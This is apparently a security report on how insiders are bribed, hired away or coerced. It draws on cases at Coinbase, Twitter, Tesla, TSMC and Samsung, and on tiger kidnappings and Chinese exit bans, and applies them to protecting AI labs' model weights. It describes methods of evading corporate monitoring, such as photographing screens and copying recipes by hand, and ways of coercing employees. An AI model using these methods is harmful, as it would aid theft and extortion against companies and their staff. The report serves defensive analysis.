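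According to the notice, 69,461 people were affected. Coinbase refused to pay the ransom and offered the same sum as a reward for information. In 2025 it spent $311.2 million on customer reimbursements and legal costs, according to the company filing reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025) reports that police in India arrested a former agent that December. The customers' lawsuits continue in New York, where a judge expects TaskUs to be a "major participant", according to Brush's *Coinbase Vendor Called 'Major' Cog In 'Insider Bribery' MDL* (2025).

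### Technology companies

Saudi officials recruited two Twitter employees in 2014 and 2015 to get information about the government's critics. One of them, Ahmad Abouammo, managed the company's media partnerships in the Middle East. He met an adviser to the Saudi royal family in London in December 2014 and received a luxury watch. He then began looking up private details of accounts, including that of a prominent critic. In early 2015, a relative's bank account in Lebanon received $100,000 for him. Another $100,000 followed after he had left Twitter, with an apology for the delay.

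According to US prosecutors, the second employee was Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who met the same adviser in Washington in May 2015. Prosecutors allege that he started opening account data within about a week and had looked at more than 6,000 accounts by November. His job was to keep the site running, which gave him no reason to look at them. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had warned Twitter about him. Twitter confronted him in December 2015 and put him on leave. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day and has never stood trial.

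A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as a foreign agent and other offences. The judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $242,000. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2024 but ordered a new sentencing. The Supreme Court then agreed to consider whether prosecutors had tried one of the counts in the right place.

In July 2020, a Russian named Egor Kriuchkov contacted a Russian-speaking employee of Tesla's Nevada factory on WhatsApp. He flew in, took the employee and some friends on a trip to Lake Tahoe, and paid for everything. He then offered the employee $500,000, later raised to $1 million, to put malware on Tesla's network so that his group could steal data and demand a ransom. The employee told Tesla, which called the FBI, and agents listened to the employee's later meetings with Kriuchkov. They arrested him in Los Angeles that August.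 He pleaded guilty, and in May 2021 a judge sentenced him to the time he had already served, about nine months.

In November 2025, hackers calling themselves Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, who present themselves as successors to the Lapsus$ group, posted pictures of internal screens at the security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike said that nobody had compromised its systems, that it had already dismissed an insider who shared pictures of a work screen, and that it had passed the case to the police. The hackers told the news site BleepingComputer that they had agreed to pay $25,000 for access to the network. They said they received login cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in, but CrowdStrike had already cut off the insider's access. The $25,000 figure comes only from the hackers, who benefit from making insiders look easy to bribe.

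Rippling, which sells personnel software, accuses its competitor Deel of paying a spy in Rippling's Dublin office. The employee said in a sworn statement in 2025 that Deel's chief executive had recruited him and that he received about €5,000 a month. Rippling says it set a trap by mentioning a nearly empty chat channel in a letter to Deel's leadership, and that he went looking for the channel within hours. Deel denies wrongdoing. In February 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco said that Rippling had alleged enough for its suit to go ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rippling to Advance Corporate Espionage Suit Against Deel* (2026).

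### The cases compared

| Case | Payment | Access | Loss | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 2012–17 | $428,500 to one insider (indictment) | Call-centre logins, then malware on office computers | $201.5 million | Jump in unlock requests, then a criminal investigation |
| SIM-swap texts, 2024 | $300 per swap offered | Power to move a phone number | Unknown | Recipients posted the texts online |
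| TD Bank, 2018–21 | Over $57,000 in gift cards | Authority to accept cash deposits | Over $470 million laundered | Federal investigation |
| C&M Software, 2025 | R$15,000 (about $2,700) | An IT operator's login | R$813 million (about $151 million) | Broker's alert, after the transfers |
| Coinbase, 2024–25 | $200 per photo (alleged) | Customer-support records | $311.2 million in costs in 2025 | Agent caught in January, ransom demand in May |
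| Twitter, 2014–15 | $200,000 and a watch to one insider | Internal account data | Data from over 6,000 accounts (alleged) | Warning from intelligence officials |
| Tesla, 2020 | Up to $1 million offered | Ability to put malware on the network | None | The employee reported it |
| CrowdStrike, 2025 | $25,000 (hackers' claim) | Own screen and login session | Screenshots | Internal investigation |
| Rippling, 2024–25 | About €5,000 a month (sworn statement) | Internal chat and sales records | Trade secrets (alleged) | A trap set by the company |

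Each insider could already do what the recruiter needed, which is a more consistent pattern in these cases than low pay or outsourcing. Low pay, the usual explanation, fits the agents in Indore well but the technology companies much less well, since Twitter's engineer had a good Silicon Valley job. Outsourcing was a factor only at Coinbase and C&M, because AT&T's and TD Bank's insiders were on the companies' own payrolls. At a phone company or a bank, the people with the necessary access are mostly junior, so a recruiter who cared only about access would still end up bribing badly paid staff. Low pay probably also makes insiders more likely to accept, but these cases can't separate the two effects. An AI lab can therefore take only limited comfort from its high salaries.

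The cases support the idea that recruiters begin small, at least when they plan a longer relationship. The C&M operator's first payment was R$5,000, Abouammo's was a watch, and TD Bank's staff got gift cards, which are easy to think of as tips. A small payment also costs the recruiter little if the person backs out. The Tesla offer is the exception, because Kriuchkov needed a single dangerous act from someone he had known for a few weeks and had no time for a gradual approach.

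Insiders also got very little of the proceeds. The bribe was about 0.2% of the loss for AT&T's best-documented insider and about 0.002% at C&M. The C&M operator may not have known what his login was worth, since the buyers had every reason not to tell him. A company that asks how much money its staff would want for causing a disaster may therefore be asking the wrong question, because an employee may think they are selling something minor.

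In most of these schemes the recruiter used the same people repeatedly, which gave the company many chances to notice. AT&T's total averages roughly 1,000 phones a day over five years, and an agent who opens hundreds of customer records without a support request leaves a record. At C&M the insider's part was over weeks before the theft, which took a few hours overnight. Monitoring for a pattern of misuse would have found little to detect. Only a limit on what one login could reach, or an alarm that stopped the transfers as they happened, would have helped much. Copying a file of model weights would be more like the C&M theft than the AT&T scheme.

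Companies found out early when employees spoke up, as at Tesla and with the SIM-swap texts, or when they were already looking, as at CrowdStrike and Rippling. At C&M, an outsider raised the alarm after the money was gone. At Coinbase and TD Bank, people close to the misconduct saw it months or years before the company understood its scale, so at least in those two cases the problem was how the information was handled.

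### What the record leaves out

These nine cases are only the ones that were discovered. Customers notice when their bitcoin disappears, and a bank notices when half a billion reais is missing, but the owner of a copied document still has it and may not notice the theft. The Twitter case is the most like ordinary espionage, and Twitter apparently learned of it from intelligence officials. Theft of research from an AI lab would be just as hard to notice, so the lack of a long list of bribed AI researchers is weak evidence that few exist.

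Known cases may understate how much insiders are paid and how careful they are. An agent who photographs a screen in a crowded office is likely to get caught, but a well-paid insider who takes one file, once, may not be, and would then be missing from any table of payments. Kriuchkov told the Tesla employee that his group had done this at other companies and that an insider from its oldest job, three and a half years earlier, still worked at the company. He was trying to calm a nervous recruit and may have been lying, but such a case would not appear in court records.

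Refusals also go unreported, because most people who get a strange text delete it. The SIM-swap offers became news only because some recipients found them odd enough to post online. Android Authority's *T-Mobile employees report being lured into scamming customers* (2024) notes that former employees were among the targets. Nobody can work out what share of people accept without knowing how many got an offer. If 10,000 workers had received the $300 text and one in a thousand had said yes, the criminals would have gained ten insiders, but the public would have seen only refusals.

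## Recruitment of chip engineers for trade secrets

Call-centre and bank staff took small bribes for routine acts. Chip engineers know how to make products that rivals can't, and companies that wanted this knowledge have mostly hired the engineers to get it.

Chipmakers are the closest precedent for AI labs. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced processors. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of its DRAM, the working memory in computers, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. A recruiter therefore has few employers to search. These companies' know-how is expensive to develop but can fit in a notebook. *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* (Diep, 2025) reports that Samsung spent five years and 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) on one generation of DRAM, and that the recipe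 has about 600 steps. Engineers can take their skills to a competitor abroad, and governments, above all China's, want those skills badly.

The comparison is weaker in two respects. A chip recipe is useless without a factory that costs billions, while a thief with model weights needs only enough hardware to run them. Samsung also bars staff from joining competitors for a period after they leave, but courts in California, where most of the leading American labs are based, don't enforce such clauses.

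### TSMC and its supplier

Chen Li-ming was a TSMC engineer who worked on yield, the share of usable chips on each silicon wafer. Chen then joined the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit, which sells chipmaking machines to TSMC. Tokyo Electron wanted TSMC to choose its etching machines, which carve circuit patterns into the wafer, for mass production of 2-nanometre chips, TSMC's newest generation. From the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, Chen repeatedly asked two former colleagues, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, for confidential data that would help Tokyo Electron win this business, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

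In August 2023 Wu met Chen in a meeting room at TSMC's headquarters, opened a file on the 2-nanometre process on a work laptop, and let Chen photograph the screen. Ko did much the same at home in May 2025, after logging in remotely. According to Domino Theory's account of the court's summary of the facts, a third engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, began using an unsuspecting colleague's password in May 2024 and sent Chen Li-ming pictures of files on the 14-angstrom process, the generation after 2-nanometre.

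TSMC noticed irregularities and reported the case on 8 July 2025, 23 months after the first photographs. Tokyo Electron fired an employee of its Taipei unit, according to Fortune (2025), and later said it had found no evidence that the 2-nanometre technology had reached third parties.

In April 2026 Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming to 10 years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two. Prosecutors had asked for 14 years for Chen Li-ming, nine for Wu and seven for Ko. The court gave Ko credit for helping to establish the facts. Wu and Ko did not appeal. The Supreme Court rejected both Chens' appeals on 30 July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

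The court also fined Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), but suspended the fine on condition that the company pay the same sum to TSMC and the treasury. The fine is roughly 0.03% of the parent company's annual revenue. Another employee at the unit, Lu Yi-yin, had deleted Chen Li-ming's images. The deleted records reappeared for unknown reasons, and Lu told the company, which told investigators, according to 謝 (2026), in *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*. Lu received a suspended sentence, and an appeal was still pending in July.

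ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* quotes the court's finding that Chen Li-ming acted "in pursuit of his personal job performance". Accounts of the verdict mention no payment to the engineers who helped him. Chen seems to have needed only old friendships and a plausible business reason for asking, since a supplier has to know something about its customer's process. AI labs have similar relationships with cloud providers and chip vendors, which also hire people from the labs.

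A second TSMC case involves an alleged Chinese intelligence network. In July 2026 prosecutors indicted a former deputy manager, surnamed Chen, whom they accuse of planning a semiconductor analysis company in China called CSMAC. *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (Hsieh and Kao, 2026) identifies the alleged recruiter as Ding Xiaohu, a Hong Kong national who worked through an intermediary and acted for an office of China's Central Military Commission. Chen allegedly copied 21 documents to impress investors and drafted a "Blue Ocean" plan to hire Taiwanese engineers. Prosecutors are seeking seven years in prison. Ding died in detention before a verdict in a separate espionage trial. TechSoda's *Ex-TSMC Manager Indicted for Stealing 21 Trade Secrets for China* reports that, according to investigators, Ding had spent more than NT$10 million on a network that included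 Taiwanese military officers, and had entered Taiwan under cover of religious exchanges, business and tourism.

### Samsung and CXMT

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's first DRAM maker, began in June 2016 with money from local governments. Two months later, prosecutors say, its head of development, who had come from Samsung, drew up a plan called Project Hefei. The plan was to obtain Samsung's process recipe by September, hire its key engineers by October, finish research in July 2017 and start production in August 2018, at 10,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*. If that account is right, CXMT needed particular people by a set date, and a company in that position will probably keep asking until some of them agree.

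Prosecutors allege that a researcher copied the steps of Samsung's recipe by hand into a notebook the company had issued, believing that it would detect copied files or photographs. They say the researcher then gave the notebook to the future head of development and recruited engineers for CXMT, choosing people who had run into trouble at Samsung or had retired into teaching. Handwriting analysis identified the researcher, who has lived in China for nearly a decade despite an Interpol notice. Prosecutors found a 98.2% match between CXMT's materials and Samsung's, and indicted ten people in December 2025.

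A former Samsung manager surnamed Kim was sentenced to seven years in prison, reduced to six on appeal. The Supreme Court ordered a retrial because the lower courts had treated separate disclosures of secrets as one offence. In April 2026 the Seoul High Court sentenced Kim to six years and four months and a fine of 200 million won, according to Miami Herald's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case*. Jeon, who had spent 28 years at Samsung, received seven years that month. The High Court cut this to five on 22 October because Jeon had gathered data on equipment investment rather than working directly on development, and had testified in other CXMT cases. Both sides had a week to appeal to the Supreme Court, according to 이 (2026), in *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*.

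Jeon's trial also raised the question of how much of a recipe engineers can remember, which also matters for algorithmic insights. Jeon first said that former Samsung engineers could rebuild the recipe from memory, but later called this impossible. Prosecutors pointed out that CXMT's version had 536 steps before the company hired a specialist in ion implantation, the stage that embeds charged atoms in the silicon, and 615 afterwards. The 79 extra steps are suggestive, but they could reflect either a stolen document or the specialist's experience. A defendant has a reason to claim that engineers worked from memory rather than from documents, so Jeon's later statement counts for more than the original claim.

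### Files for Russia, and an acquittal

In July 2025 a court in Rotterdam sentenced a Russian engineer to three years in prison for breaching sanctions. The engineer had worked at ASML and the Dutch chipmaker NXP, copied files from them, and shared information with a contact in Russia. Russia has little advanced chipmaking, so even older production methods were useful to it. Similarly, an AI lab's second-best techniques could be valuable to groups other than its leading competitors.

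The Micron case shows how hard it can be to hold the final buyer of stolen secrets accountable. In 2015 the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC hired Stephen Chen, who had run Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary. UMC then agreed to develop DRAM for Fujian Jinhua, a new state-backed Chinese company. Two Micron engineers followed Chen to UMC, and one of them, Kenny Wang, took more than 900 files. US prosecutors valued the secrets at up to $8.75 billion.

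UMC pleaded guilty in October 2020 to receiving a stolen trade secret and paid a $60 million fine. A judge in San Francisco acquitted Fujian Jinhua after a bench trial in February 2024 because prosecutors had not proved that it obtained the stolen data. Jinhua had paid UMC to develop memory technology, and the engineers who handled Micron's files worked for UMC. A rival AI company that commissioned a model from a contractor could be equally far removed from the theft. The US Commerce Department had cut Jinhua off from American equipment in 2018, which stalled its memory business more than five years before the verdict.

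### What recruiters offered

Almost none of these cases involve payment for documents, the usual arrangement in cases with small bribes. The closest example is the Rotterdam defendant, whom prosecutors suspected of receiving tens of thousands of euros.

Higher pay is more common. CXMT offered three to five times what Samsung paid, according to Chen and Hsiao's *Samsung ex-employees indicted for leaking DRAM tech to CXMT*. Jeon allegedly received 2.9 billion won (about $2 million) over six years, including a 300 million won signing payment and stock options worth the same amount, according to Wccftech's *Former Samsung Engineer Gets 7 Years in Prison*. The total is about 0.2% of what Samsung spent developing the technology.

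A senior post may appeal more to someone whose career has stalled. Seoul prosecutors indicted two former Samsung executives, aged 66 and 60, who had become chief executive and head of development at a Chinese chip company, according to Asia Business Daily's *'4 Trillion Invested' Former Samsung Electronics Executives Smuggling Core Semiconductor Technology*. Stephen Chen later became president of Jinhua. Many AI researchers are younger and already very well paid, so offering them a multiple of their salary would be expensive. The chance to run a laboratory with a large computing budget and nobody to overrule them might tempt more of them.

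A recruit with equity in the company gains more the better the stolen knowledge works, and so has a reason to keep helping after the first delivery. Prosecutors alleged that the older of the two executives held a large stake in the Chinese company. People founding their own companies may need no recruiter, and the former Google engineer Linwei Ding also had a start-up in China to promote.

State talent programmes pay recruits through research posts or grants. In 2024 South Korea's Supreme Court upheld a two-year sentence for a professor at KAIST, a leading science university, who had passed research on sensors for self-driving cars to China while taking part in its Thousand Talents scheme. An academic can easily see such money as ordinary funding, particularly when colleagues hold similar posts.

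### When a job offer is a bribe

A job offer can serve as a bribe because the payment arrives later, as a salary under an ordinary contract. The new employer never has to ask for documents, since candidates may offer them to show what they can do. In 2026, the Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK Hynix employee who leaked image sensor secrets while looking for work at Chinese companies, including Huawei's chip unit (Wang, 2026, *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*). The alleged CSMAC plan used documents in a similar way, to win over investors. In both cases the theft would have come before any reward, so a search for unexplained income would have found nothing.

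Companies may lawfully offer a rival's engineer higher pay, and the engineer may use general skills in the new job. It becomes a crime when someone copies, discloses or uses protected information, and an employer that knows about it can also be guilty. In one clear case, UMC admitted that its IT department had found Micron material on an engineer's computer, and that the company then gave the engineer a laptop not connected to its network.

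Hiding a job suggests that both the employer and the recruit know it could get them into trouble. Financial News reports that CXMT set up a fake fertiliser company to get round Samsung's ban on joining competitors. Staff there were instructed to assume that South Korean intelligence was always nearby, and to send four heart symbols if the police arrested them. In Taiwan, Chinese companies need official permission to operate. In August 2025, the Investigation Bureau announced 16 cases of alleged illegal recruitment. One of the companies, Novosense Microelectronics, allegedly left staff off the local insurance rolls and paid them in US dollars through firms in Singapore and Hong Kong, according to Focus Taiwan's *China IC firm employee indicted over illegal operations in Taiwan*.

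Cases in which senior people change jobs openly are harder to judge. Lo Wei-jen, a former head of research at TSMC, joined Intel in 2025. TSMC is suing him, and Taiwanese authorities have opened a national security inquiry, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (2026). TSMC says Lo told it he was going to an academic institution. Intel has rejected the allegations. Someone who has spent decades on a process can help a rival avoid dead ends without taking any files, and a court would struggle to separate trade secrets from experience. AI labs face the same difficulty many times a year when they hire each other's senior researchers.

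### How the material got out

| Case | Inducement | Method | Discovery | Latest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC and Tokyo Electron | Requests from a former colleague; no reported payment | Photographs of screens, remote log-in, borrowed password | TSMC's internal investigation | 10, 6, 3 and 2 years; final |
| TSMC and CSMAC | Role in a start-up (alleged) | 21 documents copied and taken home (alleged) | TSMC's monitoring and a separate spy inquiry | Indicted July 2026 |
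| Samsung and CXMT | Multiples of salary, senior posts, stock options | Handwritten notes (alleged) | Criminal investigation, more than seven years later | Kim 6 years 4 months; Jeon 5 years |
| ASML and NXP | Cash (suspected) | Files copied and passed to a contact | Reportedly a tip from Dutch intelligence | 3 years |
| Micron, UMC and Jinhua | Jobs | More than 900 files copied | Micron's complaint to Taiwanese authorities | UMC fined $60 million; Jinhua acquitted |

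A Chinese employee of SK Hynix printed about 3,000 pages of technical material before leaving for Huawei in 2022. A South Korean court convicted the employee in 2024.

Companies discovered theft fastest when it left a record on their own systems. Prosecutors said TSMC recovered all 21 CSMAC documents before anyone could use them in China. Photographing a screen leaves much less evidence, because the computer records only that an authorised employee opened a file. This probably helps explain why TSMC's report came almost two years after the first photographs in the Tokyo Electron case. Handwritten notes leave no record on the network, and investigators found the CXMT notebook only because they were already looking into former employees. They also found Jeon while investigating Kim.

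The CXMT copyist's use of a notebook suggests that Samsung's monitoring ruled out faster methods. Copying 600 steps by hand is slow but possible, and copying a short description of a new AI training method would take an evening.

### Changes in law, and whether they work

Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 to cover trade secrets in "national core key technologies", a list that includes chip processes more advanced than 14 nanometres. Taking such secrets for a foreign government or organisation carries five to twelve years in prison, and taking them for use abroad carries three to ten. Companies can also be prosecuted for failing to supervise staff. The law was largely a response to China, but according to Domino Theory, prosecutors first used it over leaks to companies from friendly countries, and the CSMAC indictment was the first to allege a transfer to China. TSMC has promised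 tighter internal controls.

South Korea has protected a list of national core technologies since 2007. In 2024 it raised the recommended maximum sentence for leaking one abroad to 18 years. In July 2025 it raised the maximum fine from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won, and prosecutors now need only show that a person knew the technology would go abroad. Courts still give much less than the maximum. *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야* (유, 2026) reports that 90% of the public want tougher punishment.

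The Netherlands widened its espionage law in May 2025 to cover sensitive information that is not a state secret, with sentences of up to eight years, or 12 in the most serious cases. The Rotterdam defendant acted before the change, so prosecutors relied mainly on sanctions law, and their case would have been weaker without the sanctions against Russia. In 2023, ASML said it was adding safeguards after a former employee in China took company data.

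There is little evidence that any of this deters people. All the conduct in both TSMC cases took place after the 2022 law took effect, although engineers may not have taken the law seriously until the first convictions in 2026. South Korean police counted 12 leaks of technology to other countries in 2022, 22 in 2023 and 27 in 2024. The increase could be due to more theft or more policing.

Punishment also falls mostly on the people who moved, while the company that hired them keeps the secrets they brought. Estimates of CXMT's share of the world DRAM market range from about 5% to 10%, and prosecutors put Samsung's lost revenue at 5 trillion won in 2024 alone. Courts could fine UMC and Tokyo Electron because both companies operate within their jurisdiction. An American court could do little to a Chinese AI company that hired a lab's researcher and never did business in the United States, though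 the company might still lose access to American chips.

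## Coercion of employees and their families

Coerced employees help in order to avoid a loss, whereas the chip engineers mostly stood to gain from helping a rival. Recruiters apply four main kinds of pressure: blackmail over a secret the person already has, a small favour that they later use to threaten them, a debt that they create and then call in, and threats against the employee or their relatives. Cases often combine these, and some also involve payment. Chinese operatives have used money, blackmail and pro-China ideology on serving and retired members of Taiwan's armed forces, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

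Threats appear less often than payments in the public record. None of the telecoms, bank or chip cases relied on a threat, as far as court documents show. But people who have given in to a threat have strong reasons to keep quiet, so threats are probably more common than the record shows.

### Blackmail over an existing secret

John Vassall was a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow. In 1954 Soviet intelligence officers photographed him having sex with men, which was then a crime in Britain, and threatened to expose him. He passed them naval documents, and later also accepted money, until British police arrested him in 1962. A judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

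The Soviets could use the photographs to blackmail Vassall only because he would have lost his job, and perhaps his freedom, if he had been exposed. England and Wales partly decriminalised sex between men in 1967, and in 1995 the United States stopped refusing security clearances solely because of sexual orientation. Both changes made it harder for foreign intelligence services to blackmail gay people. An AI lab can reduce the risk of blackmail on a smaller scale by telling staff in advance which problems, such as past drug use or an old conviction, they can disclose without losing their jobs.

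Recruiters can also steal employees' personal secrets in bulk. RAND's 2024 report on model weights cites the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which hackers based in China accessed tens of millions of background-check records after stealing a subcontractor's login. The forms for these checks ask applicants about debts, drug use and foreign relatives. A lab that vets its staff more thoroughly would face a similar risk, because its vetting files would list employees' vulnerabilities.

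### A small favour that becomes a threat

A recruiter who finds no secret to use against an employee can create one. RAND describes a recruiter who plays down a small breach, such as copying one file, then later calls it very serious and threatens to report it unless the employee continues. A foreign intelligence service can avoid direct contact by having a local criminal offer the employee $1,000 for the first breach.

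An employee doesn't have to know who they are helping. RAND's report points out that a recruiter can pretend to be anyone and choose a story that suits the target's beliefs. The recruiter might describe a plan to slow AI down to someone who thinks progress is too fast, or pose as a campaigner for openness to someone who thinks their lab is too secretive. The employee could hand over the first document out of conviction and learn only later that a government or a gang has it.

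Each act the employee commits to avoid exposure gives the recruiter more to expose. Admitting to handing over the first file might mean an unpleasant meeting with a manager, but by the tenth it might mean prison. Confessing therefore does the employee the least harm right after the first favour, but that is also when it is easiest to believe that nothing more will come of it.

A 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extends this method to algorithmic insights, where it may work even better. Researchers who are unsure what their lab counts as secret can't tell whether they have broken a rule, so a recruiter could frighten them with something the lab would have forgiven or never prohibited. They could find out only by asking the lab, which the threat discourages.

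### Debt

The operation in Taiwan that Martin and Heijmans mention, in which Chinese operatives find soldiers in debt and offer them loans, is the best-described example of debt as a recruiting tool. A retired officer told the Taiwanese broadcaster FTV News that an online questionnaire asks for the reader's occupation and then offers a small loan. If a soldier can't repay it, the lender says the soldier's manuals are harmless and not confidential, and offers to waive the interest for that period in exchange for photographing them.

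The lender can now use both the debt and the photographs against the soldier. Waiving one period's interest leaves the loan outstanding, so the lender can make the same offer again next month. According to FTV, the targets are often ordinary soldiers with no access to classified material. They may still be useful because they can introduce colleagues.

In October 2024 Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense announced that investigators had broken up a network that a woman surnamed Lee had tried to build by offering loans to serving and former military personnel. Soldiers and security agencies had reported Lee to the ministry between October 2023 and March 2024.

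Taiwan prosecuted 64 people for spying for China in 2024, four times as many as in 2021, and serving soldiers and veterans were the largest group, according to the Taipei Times. Those figures cover every method of recruitment, and nobody has published the share that involved loans. Some of the rise may reflect more active policing. Taiwan's National Security Bureau says China pays recruits through digital payment services and cryptocurrency, which are hard to trace, so an employer watching for odd bank deposits would probably miss these payments.

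A Taipei Times (2025) editorial proposed that the armed forces offer soldiers interest-free loans and well-paid overtime, and impose strict penalties on those who use illegal lenders. The loans are a good idea, because a soldier who can borrow from the army doesn't need an illegal lender online. The penalties would probably backfire, because a soldier already in debt to an illegal lender would have another reason to hide it, and the lender could threaten to expose them.

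Most AI researchers earn too much for a small loan to trap them, but gambling losses or money borrowed against company shares could still put them in financial trouble. A lab's contractors, cleaners and junior support staff have ordinary incomes. A hardship fund covering all these workers would cost very little compared with what a lab spends on computing.

### Violence against employees and relatives

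British and Irish police use the term "tiger kidnapping" for taking a hostage, usually a relative, to make someone with access commit a crime. The name refers to how the gang stalks its target beforehand.

On the night of 19 December 2004, armed men, some posing as police officers, went to the homes of Chris Ward and Kevin McMullan, two officials of Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. They held Ward's family at home and took McMullan's wife away. They ordered both men to go to work as usual the next day at the bank's Belfast headquarters. That evening, Ward walked out with a bag containing about £1 million and handed it over, apparently as a test. The gang then collected the rest in a van, taking £26.5 million in all. Nobody raised the alarm until late that night.

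The gang seems to have known that it needed both officials to reach the money, so it threatened both households. Its method exposes a serious weakness in the two-person rule, which requires a second authorised person for a sensitive action. The rule works well against bribery, because the recruiter must find two dishonest people who will trust each other. A gang willing to use violence only has to threaten a second family, which is harder than threatening one but clearly possible.

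Police blamed the Provisional IRA, which denied it. No court has convicted anyone of the robbery itself. Police arrested Ward in November 2005, and prosecutors accused him of being the gang's inside man. Their case collapsed in October 2008 and the judge acquitted him. Ward's three years under suspicion could reasonably deter other employees from admitting that they gave in to a threat.

Northern Bank withdrew its banknotes and issued new ones, which made much of the haul difficult to spend. An AI lab could not do the equivalent because it cannot recall copied files.

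Violent gangs have also used recruited insiders to gather information before coercing other employees. In February 2006, robbers posing as police stopped the manager of a Securitas cash depot in Kent, while others seized his wife and child. The kidnapping got the gang into the depot, where they stole £53 million. One of the men convicted, Ermir Hysenaj, had taken a job there and filmed the inside with a hidden camera.

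More recently, kidnappers have gone after people who own cryptocurrency, because an owner can transfer it in minutes and no bank can reverse the payment. In January 2025 a gang in central France seized David Balland and his partner. Balland co-founded Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys. The kidnappers cut off one of his fingers and demanded a ransom from another Ledger co-founder. Police freed both victims within two days. That May, masked men in Paris tried to drag the daughter and grandson of Pierre Noizat, chief executive of the exchange Paymium, into a van, but passers-by fought them off. In February 2026 kidnappers held a French magistrate and her mother for about 30 hours because the magistrate's partner worked for a cryptocurrency company.

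The kidnappers in these cases wanted a payment rather than an employee's help in stealing from an employer, but the cases are still relevant to AI labs. The victims were often relatives, who have no security training and no reason to expect an attack. The gangs were also not especially sophisticated. French prosecutors charged 25 people over some of the 2025 attacks, many of them barely adults and several of them minors. RAND's report says that extortion in general takes little sophistication, since even a petty criminal can find out where someone lives and threaten to stab them.

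No one is publicly known to have kidnapped an AI researcher or a researcher's relative to obtain model weights. Weights would also be harder to extort and profit from than cash or cryptocurrency, since a gang would have to hold its hostages until the copying finished and then find a buyer.

### Pressure from a home government

Within its own territory, a government can refuse someone a passport, investigate a relative's business, or impose an exit ban, which stops a person from leaving the country. RAND's report cites an accusation that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families, and reporting that China intimidates exiles around the world on an unmatched scale.

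The American academics Chris Carr and Jack Wroldsen counted 128 cases of China imposing exit bans on foreigners between 1995 and 2019, including 29 Americans and 44 Canadians. Many arose from business disputes. In 2018 Chinese authorities barred two young Americans, Victor and Cynthia Liu, from leaving after a family visit, to pressure their father, a fugitive banker, to return to China. The ban lasted more than three years. In July 2025 it emerged that China was preventing a Wells Fargo banker and an employee of the US Patent and Trademark Office from leaving.

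Officials also pressure relatives who live in China. Gulchehra Hoja, a Uyghur journalist in Washington, said in 2018 that the authorities had detained more than 20 members of her family because of her reporting. She kept reporting. In her case and the Lius', as in most documented cases, China wanted someone to be silent or to come home. There is much less public evidence that it has used relatives to make an engineer steal technology, although people under that kind of pressure would have little reason to go public.

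Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires citizens and organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep what they know of it secret. Obstructing that work can bring a warning or up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the conduct amounts to a crime. Chinese police can't enforce this against an engineer in San Francisco, but the law matters when the engineer visits China or has parents, property or a company there. A Chinese firm that hires an AI lab's former researcher is more exposed, because the authorities can reach all its staff and assets. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, has argued that the text matters less than people think, since the authorities could apply the same pressure without it.

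Other governments can compel help too. American and British law allows the authorities to order communications companies to assist with surveillance, in secret and with limited routes of appeal. Those powers bind companies that receive an order and don't place a general duty on citizens, but an AI company with offices in several countries has to consider the law in each.

Most employees with relatives in China are probably not compromised. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has listed 224 reported instances of Chinese espionage in the United States since 2000. About 2.4 million people born in China live in the country. Even if a different one of them had committed each act, that would be about one person in 10,000. If investigators had also missed 99 out of every 100 cases, the share would be about 1%. The assumption that these immigrants committed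 every act is far from true, because the list includes hacking from abroad and spies born in America.

This calculation has limits because AI lab staff are much more attractive targets than the average immigrant, so recruiters must approach them at a higher rate. But suspicion also does harm. *MIT Technology Review* examined the US Justice Department's China Initiative in 2021 and found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, while only about a quarter had been convicted. In a survey of Chinese-American scientists published in 2023, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. A researcher who expects colleagues to treat a threat against their mother as evidence of disloyalty will probably not report it, so a lab that singles out people with family abroad may be less likely to hear about real cases.

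### The Palantir case

In November 2026 American prosecutors charged Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian, with acting as an agent of the Russian government, conspiracy, interstate stalking and identity document fraud, over an operation that came close to employees of a Silicon Valley company. The charging documents don't name the company, but several news organisations have identified it as Palantir, whose software the US military and Ukraine use.

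*Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) gives the fullest account of D'iu's case. His handlers allegedly recruited him on Telegram and told him he was working for "the Motherland". He flew from Istanbul to Mexico in June 2026 and crossed illegally into the United States. He had earlier asked for help with the border on a Russian-language Facebook page, according to WDBO's *Russian national accused of spying on employees* (2026).

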